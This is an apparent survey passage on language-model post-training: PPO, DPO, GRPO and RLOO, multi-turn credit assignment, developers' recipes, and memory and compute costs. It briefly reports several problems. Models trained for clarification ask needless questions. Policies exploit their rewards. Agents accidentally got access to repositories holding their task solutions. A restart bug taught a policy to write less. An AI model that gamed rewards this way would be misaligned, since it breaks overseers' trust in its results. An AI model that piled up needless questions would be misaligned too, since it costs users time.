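The best evidence comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with help from the starting model, the instructed model or the trained model. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the starting model. Those who used the instructed model worked more slowly than those who used the starting model because it asked so many needless questions.

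Training also made the model ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Simulated users may contribute to this if they always reply. In the earlier example, asking is worth 0.9 only if the user replies. If more than about 44% of users gave up instead, guessing would be better, but a policy trained with a simulator that always replies would not learn this.

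### A whole run as one action

An agent that searches the web or edits files may take dozens of turns before anything can be scored. Developers can still give the whole run one reward and apply it to every token the model wrote. Feng explains why this works in *Training LLMs using RL*. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's replies. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient estimate remains unbiased, but its variance can be very large because every choice is credited with the reward for the whole run.

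Replies from outside the model add a kind of noise that doesn't exist within a response. Suppose nine users in ten reply clearly to the question in the earlier example, leading to an answer worth 1, and the tenth replies vaguely, leading to an answer worth 0. Asking then earns 0.9 on average. If the policy asks half the time and the baseline is 0.7, a vague reply makes the update lower the probability of asking, even though asking was the right choice. The update also lowers the probability of the final answer, which may have been the best response to a vague reply. For the parameter that controls asking, the estimated gradient averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Exact predictions of the value of asking and of guessing would remove that noise entirely.

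Using one reward for the whole response makes the gradient estimate noisier as the number of turns grows. Let $v$ be the variance of the final reward, mostly due to chance, and let each of $H$ turns contribute a gradient term of variance $\sigma^2$. If every turn is credited with the whole outcome, the estimate's variance is about $H v \sigma^2$. With exact predictions of the expected final reward before and after each turn, each turn would be credited only with the change in prediction, and the total variance would be about $v\sigma^2$. Treating a 50-turn run as one action would then require about 50 times as many samples for the same precision. Real critics reduce the number of samples by much less. On the terminal tasks of Wei and colleagues, PPO with a critic matched GRPO while using a quarter as many runs per update.

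DPO on whole runs mishandles luck in a different way. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that it could teach agents how to explore, but their derivation assumes that only the model adds text. The more general formula of Zhong and colleagues has an extra term for the difference between the expected and actual outlook after each reply. This term is zero within a response. Suppose two conversations open with the same question, and one user happens to reply more clearly. The extra term accounts for that difference, but DPO omits it and so attributes the whole preference to the model's own words.

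Predictions for each turn are a natural compromise between one reward per run and one per token. The critic of Shani and colleagues makes a single prediction at the start of each turn. VinePPO's extra samples could also start at turn boundaries, but only where developers can return the environment to an earlier state. For example, they can restore a file system from a copy, but they can't take back an email the agent has sent.

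## Which methods do model developers use, and what do they cost?

Developers' technical reports show which methods teams chose for large training runs. The reports are weaker evidence about which method is best, because few teams can afford to train a large model twice to compare methods.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO in 2022. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, in six rounds that each used new preference data from the latest models. Meta reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

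The Allen Institute for AI then added a third stage. According to Lambert, its Tülu 3 recipe started with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training with DPO and then a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. For R1, DeepSeek shifted most of the effort to verifiable rewards. After a short supervised stage, it ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until training converged, then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 filtered examples. It used reward models for general preferences only in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow much the same recipe.

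### Where preference training went

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a training recipe with all its data and code. The recipe is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO. The DPO stage for the reasoning models used 200,000 pairs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model's would usually be better, so neither people nor a reward model compared them. Training Olmo to imitate only the preferred responses made it worse, but training it on the pairs with DPO improved it. The final stage combined verifiable rewards with a language model's judgements of chat responses.

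| Benchmark, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO accounts for nearly all of the gain in programming and most of the gain in chat, while reinforcement learning accounts for the gain in following instructions. Each stage started from the previous one, so we can't tell from the scores how much reinforcement learning would have improved the model without DPO. DPO produced its gains even though Olmo wrote neither response in the training pairs, which qualifies Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs should come from close to the policy being trained.

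Some developers use little or no preference training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the response to every training prompt, so a reward model would only have added noise. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Its developers used preference pairs only in a short stage that stopped two small models from repeating themselves endlessly. They trained the largest model with a GRPO variant, using rewards from programs and judge models, and used no reinforcement learning on two mid-sized models.

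Other developers still use preferences but have changed how responses are judged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the reward model that outputs a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human labels. Those labels still matter, because a policy that grades its own work could reward errors it doesn't recognise. *Kimi K2* (2025) also includes self-critique in a joint reinforcement learning stage. NVIDIA uses more human data. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) writes out a judgement before scoring, and its training data include human comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

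### Training specialists and combining them

The largest recent recipes train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, programming and chat, and then combine them. The most common way to do this is on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and a specialist "teacher" computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. In DeepSeek-V4's version, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimises

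$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th teacher and $w_i$ its weight. The usual RLHF objective has a similar form, with the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ in the teacher's place. With a trained teacher, the student needs no reward, and every token gets its own training signal.

DeepSeek used this method, with more than ten teachers, to replace the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. Lambert reports nine teachers for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and programming tasks. NVIDIA adopted distillation in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). RLHF can now play a small part in training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the teacher trained with RLHF handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. Some benchmark scores peaked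 within a few steps and then fell, so the developers still had to choose when to stop.

DeepSeek argues that distillation avoids the performance losses that often come from averaging specialists' weights. K2-Horizon's developers, however, merged five specialists' weights in a few minutes with little loss in performance. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the starting model scored 45.2, the specialist 58.7 and the merged model 59.3. The clearest loss was on a banking benchmark, where the starting model scored 11.0, the specialist 24.0 and the merged model 19.5.

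### How much do the recipes agree?

Olmo 3, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, Mellum 2 and K2-Horizon all use GRPO or a variant of it, and Kimi K2's regression objective also compares each response with its group's average. The recipes differ mostly in the details around this comparison. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, by Huang and colleagues, reports "little consensus on core algorithmic choices", such as the objective, among leading open recipes. This is true of the details but understates what the recipes share.

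| Choice | One approach | Another approach |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the loss | Within each response first (K2-Horizon) | Over all tokens in the batch (Olmo 3) |
| Age of samples | One update on each fresh batch (Nemotron 3 Nano) | Up to five versions old (K2-Horizon) |
| Large importance ratios | Cap the weight at 2 (K2-Horizon) | Mask the affected samples (Nemotron 3 Nano) |
| Order of rewards | Checkable tasks first, judged tasks later (Rufus-Air) | All tasks together (Nemotron 3) |
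| Combining skills | Distillation (DeepSeek-V4) | Merging weights (K2-Horizon) |

K2-Horizon's developers chose its averaging method so that long runs would not dominate an update. Liu and colleagues criticised this kind of averaging for favouring long wrong responses.

The disagreement about training order is harder to settle because both sides want to stop the policy from exploiting its rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe built on a GLM base model, puts judged rewards last so that the policy has less time to exploit them. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on everything at once was more stable and led to less exploitation than NVIDIA's earlier staged approach. The two teams used different models and tasks, and neither finding rules out the other.

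Closed developers disclose much less. Lambert writes that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. OpenAI offers DPO to customers, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini on 438 preference pairs per run. The service does not show how OpenAI trains its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published recipes that would show whether their current models use PPO, GRPO or another method to learn from preferences.

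### An estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With a common set-up, training needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Running the model needs only 2 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB to train and 16 GB to run.

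The table's figures hold if all the models are the same size and PPO and RLOO keep a second copy of the policy for generating text. The table also counts arithmetic operations, with about 2 per parameter for each token processed or generated and about 6 per parameter for each token used in training.

| | PPO | RLOO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Policy, critic | Policy | Policy |
| Only run | Reward model, reference model, generating copy | Reward model, reference model, generating copy | Reference model |
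| Memory for trained models | 256 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory for models only run | 48 GB | 48 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | 304 GB | 176 GB | 144 GB |
| Operations per parameter for each response token | 20 | 12 | 8 |

These estimates are lower bounds because they leave out the intermediate results that training stores and the memory that generation uses for the text so far. At 80 GB per GPU, the totals need at least four, three and two GPUs respectively. A DPO run can save another 16 GB by computing the reference model's probabilities once, before training.

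RLOO needs less arithmetic per response than PPO only because it has no critic. This advantage disappears if RLOO samples more responses per prompt. With four, it needs 48 operations per parameter at each token position, compared with 20 for PPO with one, but it also learns from four times as many responses.

GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. By this count it takes 144 GB and 8 operations, the same as DPO. That may be one reason developers readily choose online training when they can check answers. The remaining difference is that DPO is faster, because it processes whole stored responses at once, while an online method has to generate each response token by token.

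### Generating, sampling and tuning

The share of training spent generating text depends mainly on response length. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the recipe for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. DPO used 8 GPUs, and reinforcement learning used 16, of which 12 trained the model and 4 generated responses. Generation takes up a much larger share of training for agents. By the end of training, K2-Horizon's specialist in office work averaged about 36,000 tokens per attempt at a task, including text returned by tools. Each update used 2,048 attempts, or over 70 million tokens. *K2-Horizon* reports that generation takes up most of the elapsed time if the system waits for the longest attempts, so its developers let generation continue during updates.

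Developers differ widely in how many responses they sample per prompt, but less in how many they use per update. Nemotron 3 Nano's developers sampled 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 per update. K2-Horizon's developers sampled 128 attempts at each of 16 tool-use tasks, also 2,048 in total, but only 8 responses to each of 128 instruction-following prompts, or 1,024. *WildTrace* (2026), which reran stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 recipe, used 8 samples per prompt for 450 steps of GRPO. Wei and colleagues found that PPO's critic gave little or no advantage at 1,000 to 2,000 responses per update, which is consistent with developers' preference for doing without one.

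Tuning multiplies these costs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trying five learning rates for DPO on a 32-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give enough detail to compare the stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in all.
- DPO took about 18 hours for a full set of learning rates, with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours.
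- The longest reinforcement learning run continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs after the first release, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $226,000.

The extension alone therefore used roughly a hundred times as much computation as one DPO run. This ratio doesn't compare runs of equal quality, since scores were still rising when the team ran out of compute. The DPO figure also excludes the computation used to generate the 200,000 pairs. Pretraining still took most of the project's time, about 47 of 56 days.

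Reinforcement learning can take less time than supervised fine-tuning. For the largest K2-Horizon model, it took 4.7 days, with specialists training in parallel, and the supervised fine-tuning that followed took 8.6 days. Settings did not transfer reliably. When the developers applied their mathematics recipe to a later version of the smallest model, its entropy collapsed, and they had to alternate between mathematics and programming.

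Agents also need environments to act in, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once. Mistakes in such systems can corrupt training. If the system restarts a response from the beginning when a machine fails partway through it, short responses are more likely to finish, and the policy learns to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the policy writes it. K2-Horizon's developers accidentally gave their agents access to private code repositories, where the agents could find solutions to their tasks.

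### Matching methods to situations

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of comparisons and little compute | DPO for one pass, with several learning rates and early stopping | DPO came close to PPO on broad benchmarks (Ivison and colleagues) but fell well short of online DPO on chat (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Strong on cost; moderate on quality, which depends on the task and data |
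| A good reward model for single responses | Online DPO, refreshed every few updates, or RLOO, with a penalty towards a fixed reference model | Controlled comparisons by Tang, Lanchantin and Swamy and their colleagues; RLOO beat PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests | Fairly strong for fresh samples, though mostly with models as judges; weak for the choice between online methods |
| A task that a program can check | GRPO or RLOO with large batches and no critic | Most open recipes from 2025 and 2026; Wei and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with PPO | Strong that it works; weak on which variant is best |
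| Long conversations | Rewards for the whole conversation, with the policy writing its own earlier turns | REFUEL and MTPO with simulated users; CollabLLM's user study | Moderate, because most of the users were simulated |
| Agents with expensive runs | One reward per run with a limit on staleness; a pretrained critic if large batches cost too much | K2-Horizon's recipe; Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks | Moderate for group methods; weak for the critic, with one training run per setting |
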